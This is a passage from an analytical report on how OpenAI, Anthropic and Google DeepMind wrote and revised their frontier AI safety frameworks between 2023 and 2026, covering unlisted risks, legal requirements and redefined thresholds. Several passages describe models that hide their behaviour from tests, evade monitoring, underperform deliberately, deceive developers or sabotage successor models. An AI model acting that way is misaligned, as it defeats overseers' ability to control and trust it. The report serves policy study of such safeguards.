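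OpenAI's criteria give a more mixed result. The danger is plausible, because one can describe step by step how dependence might lead to isolation and then to serious harm. It could also be severe. If a chatbot had 500 million users and dependence killed or gravely injured one in 100,000 of them, that would be 5,000 people. It is debatable whether the danger is new, because people formed attachments to simpler chatbots before 2021, though far fewer people used them.

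Emotional dependence is difficult to measure in the way OpenAI requires. To find out what an attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses requests and gives it the best available tools. This works for bioweapons, but emotional dependence involves no attacker. The risk depends on how the normal model responds to ordinary people over months. Researchers could study this through surveys and usage records but would struggle to capture it in a test before release.

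Emotional dependence most clearly fails the last criterion, because the harm is gradual and OpenAI could reduce it by changing how the model responds or encouraging users to take breaks. OpenAI therefore has good grounds under its own rules for leaving this risk out of its framework. It says it studies emotional well-being separately.

Under Anthropic's framework, dependence on chatbots would probably not count as a catastrophic risk unless it became common enough to destabilise society. The Usage Policy would help little, since a lonely person who talks to a chatbot all evening isn't breaking any rules. That leaves research on AI's social effects, which could reveal the problem, but the framework sets no threshold at which such findings would delay a release.

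All three companies could handle emotional dependence well through other teams. But those teams would have to persuade managers to delay a profitable model without the help of a promise made in advance, which a framework is supposed to provide under the precommitment argument. A company could neglect a danger even after somebody has noticed it.

### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the Frontier Governance Framework applies relevant parts of it to legal requirements. But the Frontier Governance Framework is broader in several ways.

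The legal document covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the voluntary framework's. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, where people can't reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

OpenAI sets out three tiers of increasing danger for loss of control. A model in the second tier can reliably hide what it's doing from many kinds of test, and one in the third can work on its own for long periods while evading even close monitoring. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about AI that improves itself. But they still give testers something to measure, and they bring several of the voluntary framework's Research Categories into the main assessment.

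Manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three dangers but is still developing a method for this one. It thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand against many forms of manipulation, such as political influence campaigns. That may be right, because such campaigns involve many accounts and real audiences, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. But relying on monitoring means adding manipulation to the list hasn't produced a threshold that could stop a release.

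Emotional dependence still doesn't fit easily into OpenAI's framework. OpenAI defines manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives examples such as election interference. A model that deliberately made users feel guilty about leaving might qualify, but one that was simply very pleasant to talk to probably wouldn't. People would also be harmed one at a time, not in a single incident.

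Two procedures in the legal document could make OpenAI more responsive to unlisted dangers. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it must record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. This resembles the minimum targets that helped Simonson and Staw's students abandon a losing product. OpenAI also has an incident plan that covers many kinds of safety problem and draws on reports from employees, users, regulators and the press, so someone could report an unexpected harm without first showing that it was on a list.

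### What the laws require

The legal framework responds mainly to two sets of rules, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles the Californian law, is due to take effect in January 2027.

The EU code does the most to make companies look for new dangers. Signing it is voluntary, but doing so gives companies a recognised way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories must always assess the risks of CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide which are systemic, meaning roughly that they have large effects and can spread widely. The code mentions public mental health as an example, so emotional dependence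 should at least come up for discussion. Signatories' evaluations must also include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

Companies that sign must reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think a framework is no longer adequate. Google promises an early review in very similar language. OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, although it can skip an update if, for example, the model's abilities haven't changed or a better model is less than a month away.

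California takes a different approach. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and it must involve one of three things:

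- expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

A company can complete its annual review without considering any other kind of harm. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year, but only to the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. Legislators would have to add a new kind of catastrophe themselves.

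New York borrowed most of this, including the annual review and a similar definition of catastrophic risk. Its law also creates an office to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. That office could point out a danger that companies had missed, though developers' duties centre on the risks in the definition.

So far, the laws seem to have lengthened companies' lists of risks without making them open-ended. OpenAI's legal framework covers manipulation and loss of control, which its voluntary one does not track as separate dangers. But it lists only the four risks that the EU code makes compulsory. OpenAI may have considered others and found that none qualified, or it may have treated the compulsory list as complete. Whether companies look further depends largely on whether their managers are content with the minimum, as it did with the tsunami estimates on Japan's coast.

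Penalties may also discourage companies from adding dangers to their frameworks. Under SB 53, a company that breaks promises in its published framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A manager who voluntarily adds a danger therefore creates a legal risk that the company could usually have avoided by leaving it out. Fines of that size are trivial for these companies, but lawsuits and bad publicity may not be. Anthropic already keeps its legal obligations in separate documents, and OpenAI now does too. This lets a company keep ambitious goals in its voluntary framework, but it could also leave the enforceable document with little beyond the legal minimum. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to its enforceable document and decides which ones are necessary, and lawyers are less likely to spot a new danger than a new legal requirement.

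### Measurable dangers and short lists

Critics objected when OpenAI introduced its criteria. The blogger thezvi complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk, but acknowledged that other AI companies shared some of its framework's faults.

A broader criticism of requiring dangers to be measurable is that people learn to measure a danger by working on it, and a company assigns more people to the dangers on its list. A danger that starts without a good test may therefore stay off the list, since nobody develops a test for a danger that isn't listed. Meanwhile, the company's reports will be full of results for the dangers it can measure, which may give managers the impression that these are the main ones.

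OpenAI's Research Categories partly solve this circular problem, because the company commits to developing tests for dangers it can't yet measure. But they cover only dangers that somebody has already identified and thinks could become severe.

Companies have reasonable grounds for listing only some risks. A list of everything that could go wrong with AI would run to hundreds of items, and staff would not know where to start. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* explains that the company wanted a sharper focus on "the specific risks that matter most". A company also needs a way to measure a risk before it can set a threshold for it. Managers can't promise to delay a model when it becomes too manipulative if nobody can tell when it has, and an unclear threshold would be easy to redefine under pressure.

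This reply justifies a short list of thresholds but not a narrow search. Testers can spend a day a week looking for anything alarming without first deciding how to measure it. Broader instructions seem to have helped radiologists notice the breast mass, for instance. A company could keep three or four thresholds and still give staff regular time to look for other risks and a duty to report them. This would take some hours away from the listed tests, which have diminishing returns anyway.

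Companies could also measure things other than a model's abilities. For emotional dependence, they might track how many users talk to a chatbot for several hours every day, or how often people in distress say they have nobody else to turn to. A sharp rise could trigger an investigation. Companies can collect these figures only after release, which is too late for a bioweapon but still early enough to act on a harm that builds up over months.

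### What the wording cannot reveal

A company's practice can be better or worse than its framework. Google's promise to keep looking for new dangers is consistent with whatever effort it may be making, from a large, talented team to an occasional meeting.

OpenAI promised in April 2025 to review its voluntary framework at least once a year and update it if necessary. If the framework stays the same, the public can't tell from the text alone whether a thorough review found no need for changes or no review took place. The company also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached its highest thresholds, but it announced the rewrite only after it had early evidence that Astra might have reached one.

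A list of safeguards cannot show how widely a company uses them. OpenAI's framework mentions using AI systems to monitor other models as an example of a possible safeguard, but readers could not tell from it how much of its work OpenAI monitored. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all the training and testing in which models used tools.

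A company can change its staffing without changing the text of its framework. OpenAI's framework assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group and company leaders, so its text would be the same whether or not the company had disbanded its preparedness team.

Better evidence would come from records of the search, such as the hours staff spent on it, the dangers they considered and their reasons for rejecting them. None of the four documents requires a company to publish such records.

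## How the frameworks have been revised

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, five of them between late February and early July 2026, and the latest version is 3.4. Google DeepMind has issued a new version every seven to nine months, most recently version 3.1. OpenAI has revised its framework once, after 16 months, and a second revision that it promised in August 2026 had apparently not appeared by late November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still uses the three tracked categories from 2025.

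Only two of Anthropic's eight revisions, in October 2024 and February 2026, added or removed a kind of danger. The more recent changes covered in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concern the wording of two thresholds and the rules for writing, redacting and reviewing such reports. TEPCO's updates to its official tsunami height were similarly limited.

### Twenty-two changes

The table below shows the main changes to the three companies' frameworks, including OpenAI's separate framework for regulators. The reasons listed are those the companies gave. A change counts as tightening if it gave a company more to look for, do or disclose. The last column shows whether the public already had evidence of the danger, from tests or from real use of AI models. A dash marks changes that concern no particular danger.

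| Date and company | Change | Stated reason | Direction | Before or after public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024, Anthropic | Added AI that speeds up AI research | Progress could outpace the company's ability to respond | Tightened | Before |
| Oct 2024, Anthropic | Made a model's ability to copy itself and survive alone a reason for more tests, no longer for stronger safeguards | The original level was too low to need them | Loosened | Before |
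| Oct 2024, Anthropic | Lengthened the test interval from three months to six | Frequent tests crowded out better ones | Loosened | – |
| Oct 2024, Anthropic | Replaced preset tests with a written case that a model is well below each threshold | Preset tests may miss new risks | Unclear | – |
| Feb 2025, Google DeepMind | Added models that deceive their developers | Models might undermine human control | Tightened | After (laboratory tests) |
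| Mar 2025, Anthropic | Added help for states' weapons programmes | To clarify when ASL-3 is not enough | Tightened | Before |
| Mar 2025, Anthropic | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests early | It added needless complexity | Loosened | – |
| Apr 2025, OpenAI | Dropped persuasion | It did not fit the new criteria | Loosened | After (OpenAI's own ratings) |
| Apr 2025, OpenAI | Moved nuclear and radiological weapons to research | They did not yet meet the criteria | Loosened | Before |
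| Apr 2025, OpenAI | Added research on models that underperform deliberately or undermine safeguards | These could lead to severe harm | Tightened | After (laboratory tests) |
| Apr 2025, OpenAI | Dropped the standing search for unknown dangers | None in the announcement | Loosened | – |
| Apr 2025, OpenAI | Allowed weaker safeguards if a rival's are weaker | The risks from the whole industry may change | Loosened | – |
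| May 2025, Anthropic | Excluded more insiders from its protection against theft | They add little to the risk | Loosened | Before |
| Sep 2025, Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation | Its research on how AI manipulates people | Tightened | After |
| Sep 2025, Google DeepMind | Extended safety reviews to some large-scale use inside the company | Internal use can also be risky | Tightened | – |
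| Feb 2026, Anthropic | Removed the promise to pause | Less careful rivals would set the pace | Loosened | – |
| Feb 2026, Anthropic | Dropped nuclear and radiological weapons | None in the announcement | Loosened | Before |
| Feb 2026, Anthropic | Added sabotage by AI in high-stakes settings | Models could tamper with their successors | Tightened | After (laboratory tests) |
| Feb 2026, Anthropic | Created Risk Reports and a Roadmap | Transparency and accountability | Tightened | – |
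| Apr 2026, Google DeepMind | Added lower thresholds | To cover significant but less than severe harm | Tightened | Unclear |
| Apr 2026, Anthropic | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews | None in the changelog | Tightened | – |
| May 2026, OpenAI | Covered manipulation and loss of control in its framework for regulators | Legal requirements | Tightened | After |

Eleven changes tightened a framework and ten loosened one. The direction depended on what the change affected, so this nearly even split doesn't count against redefinition under pressure as it normally would. Eight of the 12 changes to the lists of dangers were additions, and both changes to reporting and outside review also tightened the frameworks. But six of the seven clear changes to duties to test, search, protect or pause loosened them, and the exception was at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI have been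 more willing to name dangers and publish reports about them than to bind themselves to act.

Dividing the changes into different rows could give a different count. The table leaves out OpenAI's claim that its 2025 version set stronger requirements for safeguards, because critics dispute it. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misbehaviour by models used inside the company. But the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so Stein-Perlman didn't consider the framework much of a commitment.

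The most worrying change for unlisted dangers is the loss of OpenAI's standing search for them. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists this search among the main processes that the first framework established.

Companies anticipated events in their original lists. OpenAI points out that it named cyberattacks in December 2023, long before August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the critical threshold. Of the eight later additions, five came after public evidence of the danger and two came before it. But the evidence usually came from tests, so companies were not waiting for a disaster before adding to their lists.

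### What Anthropic learned in its first year

Anthropic's October 2024 review of its policy's first year is the closest thing in the revision history to an admission of lock-in. The original policy required new tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. Anthropic found that the three-month rule "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing" and over improving their methods.

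For example, if a round of tests takes a team four weeks, testing every three months takes up about 31% of the year, and testing every six months about 15%. The more frequent schedule leaves the team eight fewer weeks a year to design better tests or look for new dangers. As Ocasio would predict, the scheduled tests displaced this other work because it had no deadline.

Anthropic also concluded that preset tests could miss emerging risks, or be too strict for the danger they were meant to detect. Its most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve them in advance was impractical. Under the new rule, staff had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, using the best evidence available. This arguably raised the standard, because passing a fixed set of tests was no longer enough. But it also made compliance harder for outsiders to check, because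 judging whether a company's argument is convincing takes much more expertise than checking whether it ran a named test.

Anthropic's staff don't seem to have been very locked in to their original plan. The original policy specified placeholder tasks for testing how well a model could work on its own. Staff replaced them with tasks they thought better, even though the policy arguably required a formal amendment first. Anthropic later listed this among the instances in which it had fallen short of the full letter of its policy, though keeping the placeholders would have made the test worse.

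Anthropic also fell short on a safety margin. Its old policy called for evaluations that could show a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from danger, but the company had not designed its tests in one area to show this. It dropped the figure because nobody could predict abilities that precisely. This looks like honest learning, since a margin that nobody can measure gives only false confidence.

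The longer interval is harder to judge. Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger, so a much larger model would still need to be tested promptly. But companies can improve a model after its main training, with better tools or further training that uses little computing power. Six months of such improvements could now accumulate between full assessments. It is also unclear how long staff knew about the problem before the company changed the rule, which had been in force for nearly 13 months.

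Anthropic's main lesson was that its policy needed more flexibility. The 2023 policy specified particular tests and controls, while the 2024 version described the results that safeguards should achieve. Anthropic went further in a later rewrite. By 2026 it considered fixed lists of future controls "overly rigid" and preferred to describe the kind of argument a developer should make. Flexibility makes it easier to abandon an obsolete test, but also easier for managers under pressure to accept a weak argument. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different views of what counts as a good risk assessment.

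### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI tracked persuasion from December 2023 until April 2025. When it dropped the category, it said it would handle the risk through its rules on political use, its investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. Five months later, Google DeepMind added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation.

The two companies seem to have moved in opposite directions because they disagreed about what a threshold is for. OpenAI wanted its main list to contain only severe dangers that it could measure and prepare for in advance, whereas Google DeepMind was willing to add a threshold while still working out how to test for it. New evidence about the danger can't explain the difference, because both companies had access to much the same research.

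Pressure may also have influenced OpenAI. Its old rules barred the release of models rated above "medium", and some of its models had already reached "medium" for persuasion, so dropping that category removed a possible obstacle to releasing later models. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the new version followed reports that the company had shortened its safety testing.

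Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI (2025) had announced in February that a revision was coming, and said it had learned from real-world testing, expert feedback and new research. It also kept biological and cyber threats on the list, although safeguards against them were likely to be expensive. The general criteria it used to exclude persuasion sound reasonable, but OpenAI published them together with the new list, so it could see which dangers each criterion would exclude before committing to it.

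None of OpenAI's replacement measures sets a level of persuasive ability that would delay a release. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would look for violations of its terms once people were using its models. This monitoring can catch an organised campaign, but it is less useful if a model is too persuasive in ordinary conversations that break no rules.

Anthropic has never set a threshold for persuasion, but its staff still found and responded to this kind of misuse. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. The company already prohibited this, but its rules were spread across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. In October 2026 it combined them into one section, which also covers building the tools for such campaigns.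 This is evidence against the strongest version of the neglect hypothesis, because staff noticed an unlisted danger and acted on it. However, they documented the new patterns only after people had used Claude this way.

OpenAI brought back manipulation 13 months after it dropped persuasion, but only in its framework for meeting legal requirements. The change seems to have been prompted by the law rather than by the company's own reviews.

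### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework and replaced its promise to pause with two sets of measures. It plans to carry out the first set whatever other companies do. The second, more demanding set is recommended for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

Anthropic explained the change by reviewing what it had hoped the policy would achieve. It had hoped to push its own staff to build safeguards and encourage other companies to adopt similar policies, and it thought both had largely happened. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would create agreement about the danger, but test results were too ambiguous for that. Finally, it had hoped that governments would help with protections no company could provide alone, but political attention shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

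Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so that it could easily comply with them, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It openly removed the promise instead, which at least made the change easier to see than redefining its duty under pressure would have.

The new Roadmap is meant to preserve the policy's role as a forcing function. It sets public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. For example, in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological filters as effectively as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such flaws. It had "moderate confidence" of doing this by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company succeeded in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between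 April and September.

Anthropic's early finish suggests that a non-binding goal can still produce hard technical work. It is weaker evidence of how the company would behave if a goal conflicted with a major release. Anthropic says it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it can't reach them, but the penalty for missing one is small. This goal also concerned weapons that the framework already listed, so meeting it doesn't show that the Roadmap makes staff more alert to unlisted dangers.

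The rewrite also narrowed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training, from all CBRN weapons to only chemical and biological ones. Anthropic didn't explain why in the announcement. It may have decided that a nuclear weapon depends more on scarce materials than on advice, or that other policies covered the risk well enough. A one-sentence explanation would have let outsiders judge whether the company had learned something about the danger or was just giving it less attention.

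Anthropic added sabotage to the list at the same time. It is concerned that models with wide access inside an AI company could tamper with the training of later models or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic had begun to act on this danger before sabotage had its own threshold. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write sabotage risk reports for later models that were clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 two weeks before the new policy took effect. The old policy may be part of the reason, because it required a similar analysis once a model became good enough at AI research.

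Critics have good reason to object to the timing of the rewrite. A promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it before the most expensive safeguards were required. The company justified the withdrawal by describing a situation in which it paused while less careful rivals moved ahead, but acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise until then, although changing it during a crisis would have looked worse and perhaps been harder to do well.

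The new policy also relies heavily on the judgement of people with an interest in the outcome. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks from other companies' models.

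In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, defends the change. He notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. These caveats make the rewrite less of a betrayal, but they also mean the promise was weaker than it sounded. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

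Both companies later slowed releases anyway. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. It contrasted this with Anthropic's withdrawn promise. Then, nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

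Anthropic's pause shows that a company can stop without having promised to. The pause is narrower than the old commitment, which Williams and Freund describe as covering development as well as release, and Anthropic can presumably end it at any time. Pausing may have been easier because OpenAI had already slowed down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues for moving slowly enough to be safe.

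In these cases, the companies changed their behaviour before their frameworks. Amodei says that Anthropic hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October Roadmap includes plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development. OpenAI introduced new monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, and this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. It intends to bring these safeguards together in its next Preparedness Framework. A company can therefore respond much faster than the dates of its framework suggest.

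### Clauses about rivals' safeguards

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

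Google DeepMind's February 2025 version was less specific. It said that the company's decision to adopt the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's current policy sets out what the company will do in several situations. The first two promises in the table apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that can automate AI research to the degree described in the policy's threshold.

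| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead over its rivals | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All relevant rivals have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
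| A rival is close behind and has weak safeguards | No specific promise, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing |

The last situation is probably the most likely in a close race, and it is also when commercial pressure to continue would be greatest. A promise that applies mainly when a company is far ahead, or when its rivals are careful too, is comparatively easy to keep.

Such clauses have a reasonable justification. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a company that keeps strict safeguards may lose customers without making anyone much safer. But suppose five companies with equally capable models all reason this way, and an attacker needs only one model with weak protection. Once one company weakens its safeguards, each of the others can truthfully argue that weakening its own adds little to the total risk. After all five have weakened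 their safeguards, none can reduce the risk much by restoring its own alone, and the industry may be stuck with a level of protection that every company considers too low.

OpenAI's conditions offer some protection against this. Keeping its safeguards stronger than the weakest rival's slows the decline, and a public admission gives governments and other companies a chance to object. If Anthropic relies on such an argument when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must also publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with competitors' and report what it did to encourage regulation. Disclosing weaker safeguards is embarrassing, which deters companies somewhat from adopting them.

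### Distinguishing learning from pressure

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the protection against theft in its ASL-3 standard, eight days before applying the standard to Claude Opus 4. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological threat in question involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen because someone defeated its filters than because one of a few employees stole the model.

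That argument is about the danger, and outsiders can examine it. But it also spared the company a difficult requirement that it would have had to meet almost immediately. The timing alone doesn't show whether the company was fixing a real mistake or avoiding the requirement. People read a rule most carefully when they are about to apply it, so an approaching deadline helps them find real mistakes, but it also gives them a motive to see mistakes where it would be convenient to find them.

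The case that pressure drove the revision is stronger for the February 2026 rewrite. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was becoming difficult to rule out confidently that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. Its reasons for removing the pause promise were about competitors, politics and what one company could achieve, and it offered no evidence that the dangers were smaller than it had thought. By contrast, the October 2024 changes were mostly about the quality of the tests, so learning is the more likely explanation for them.

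If companies are learning honestly, they should find that some of their loosenings were mistakes and reverse them. None of the ten loosenings in the table seems to have been reversed in the same voluntary framework. OpenAI covered manipulation again, but in a legal document, and Anthropic's pause was a separate decision. Ten changes in about two years are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits companies responding to pressure somewhat better than it fits learning.

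When companies drop a danger or a duty from a framework, they could state what evidence would make them restore it. OpenAI could say what kind of persuasion test would be good enough for it to put persuasion back on its main list, and Anthropic could say what would make it reconsider nuclear weapons. Outsiders would then have something to check at the next revision besides the company's own explanation.

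## How companies have judged and redefined their thresholds

The company that built a model usually decides both whether the model has crossed a threshold and what the threshold means. Test results are often unclear, so a company can reinterpret or rewrite the definition as its models get close. It may do so because the original wording was vague, because staff have learned something about the danger, or because complying would be expensive. Careful readers should have been able to notice vague wording before it mattered, and the company should be able to explain what its staff learned. Cost is the more likely explanation when a change loosens a requirement just before it would apply.

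### The requirements Anthropic missed in 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of its original policy. The least serious was that evaluations were three days late, about 3% of a three-month interval. A more serious one was that some evaluations had left out best-of-N sampling, in which a model attempts a task several times and testers keep the best answer, or chain-of-thought prompting, in which it reasons step by step before answering. A model that succeeds at a task on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so a test that allows only one attempt can make a dangerous ability look rare. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models' abilities by much.

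Anthropic began to systematically track gaps like the missing techniques. It changed the rules in response to the other three lapses: the late round, the replaced placeholder tasks and the safety margin.

The placeholder tasks, which stood in for work that takes an expert two to eight hours, resulted from vague wording, while the margin resulted from new knowledge. Cost probably contributed to the longer interval. But staff used the delay in the late round to improve the tests, so the delay is poor evidence that they were avoiding work. Anthropic also reported all four lapses itself, and outsiders would have struggled to discover most of them.

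### Four definitions of automated research

Anthropic has had much more trouble defining its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In March 2025, it split the threshold in two. A model crossed the lower one if it could "fully automate entry-level AI research work" and the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute.

By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer apply the lower threshold with much confidence. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both thresholds with one, which a model crossed if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

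In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) defined two ways to cross the threshold: either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI had plausibly caused "double the rate of progress" that Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. In July, Anthropic made the second route harder by requiring that progress also be double "the fastest rate of extended progress" that the company has seen without such help, measured over at least three generations of models.

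The table below applies the four definitions to invented cases. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, developers use three times as much computing power in a year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which multiplies effective compute by nine. At double that rate, developers make two years' progress in one, which multiplies effective compute by 9 × 9 = 81. In all of these invented cases, effective compute grew ninefold a year from 2018 to 2024, and this is the fastest pace on record without much help from AI. Models can also do all of an entry-level researcher's work, and any speed-up from AI could lead to further speed-ups.

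| Case | Yearly growth without AI | Actual yearly growth | March 2025 (lower threshold) | Feb 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does junior work but doesn't speed up progress | 9× | 9× | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI offsets a slowdown | 3× | 9× | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI more than offsets a slowdown | 3× | 27× | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI doubles the pace | 9× | 81× | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
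| AI could replace all research staff, but scarce chips keep the pace unchanged | 9× | 9× | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic loosened its thresholds most in February. After that change, it could have given all its junior research to AI without crossing any threshold for AI research. Anthropic had already done most of what crossing the lower threshold would have required, although the timing of the change suggests that it was avoiding those requirements. They were the ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic had introduced in May 2025, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had just published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 that covered much of what the written case would have needed. The new policy also made sabotage a separate threshold, so staff could keep assessing that risk without having to decide what an entry-level researcher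 does.

Vague wording is therefore the better explanation for why Anthropic dropped the lower threshold, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't replace it. In February, Anthropic wrote that it might be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter requirements. It repeated this in July without adding any.

Anthropic reworded the threshold in April after readers noticed that the February definition could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. That would be much easier to reach, because doubling the research effort might raise yearly growth only from ninefold to, say, twelvefold. Anthropic ruled out this reading, which made the threshold harder to cross. But it also added the test of replacing research staff and began comparing progress with what would happen without AI. Anthropic said the rewording didn't significantly change the substance, but three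 answers in the table change from no to yes under the new wording. A company trying to avoid its duties would be unlikely to make such a change.

In July, Anthropic reversed two of those three answers. It decided that constant or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress was still dramatically faster than it would be without AI. The threshold is meant to detect AI that improves itself faster and faster. Anthropic reasons that if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may well continue at the same pace.

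That is a fair argument about the second case in the table, but the new wording also excludes the third, where progress is one and a half times as fast as the old record and three times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic's explanation covers only constant or slowing progress, so it doesn't justify excluding a case in which progress has clearly sped up.

Even the second case could be more dangerous than it looks if, for example, a chip shortage caused the slowdown and then ended. If AI still doubled the pace, yearly growth could jump from 9-fold to 81-fold, and the company would cross the threshold with little warning. Anthropic counts expected doublings as well as observed ones, which would help if staff foresaw the end of the shortage. Its baseline is also the past rate of progress without significant help from AI, so the threshold won't rise as AI speeds up research.

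Anthropic says that the July change followed further discussion and that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its three definitions in less than five months support that. To judge whether the burden of compliance also played a part, one would need to know how fast Anthropic thought, at the time of the change, that progress would have been without AI. The rewording saved the company from having to declare the threshold crossed if that estimate was about half the actual rate, but made no immediate difference if it was well above half.

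OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing progress with a fixed year. Under its 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI would not count AI that merely offsets a slowdown either. But it has kept a lower threshold, which a model reaches when its effect is like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published five days before Anthropic's announcement about Opus 4.6, OpenAI used two coding and debugging tests to rule out this level for its latest coding model.

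In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower thresholds, another move towards earlier warnings. The change gave staff more to track, so a wish to avoid extra work doesn't explain it. Vague wording doesn't explain it either, because the company was extending its framework rather than clarifying it. Google DeepMind may have learned that models could do serious damage before reaching its original thresholds. It may also have found the new levels easier to add because they demanded less of it.

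### Biological weapons

When Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it took on a burden it might have avoided. Its tests were inconclusive, so it could have argued that the model was still far enough below the CBRN threshold.

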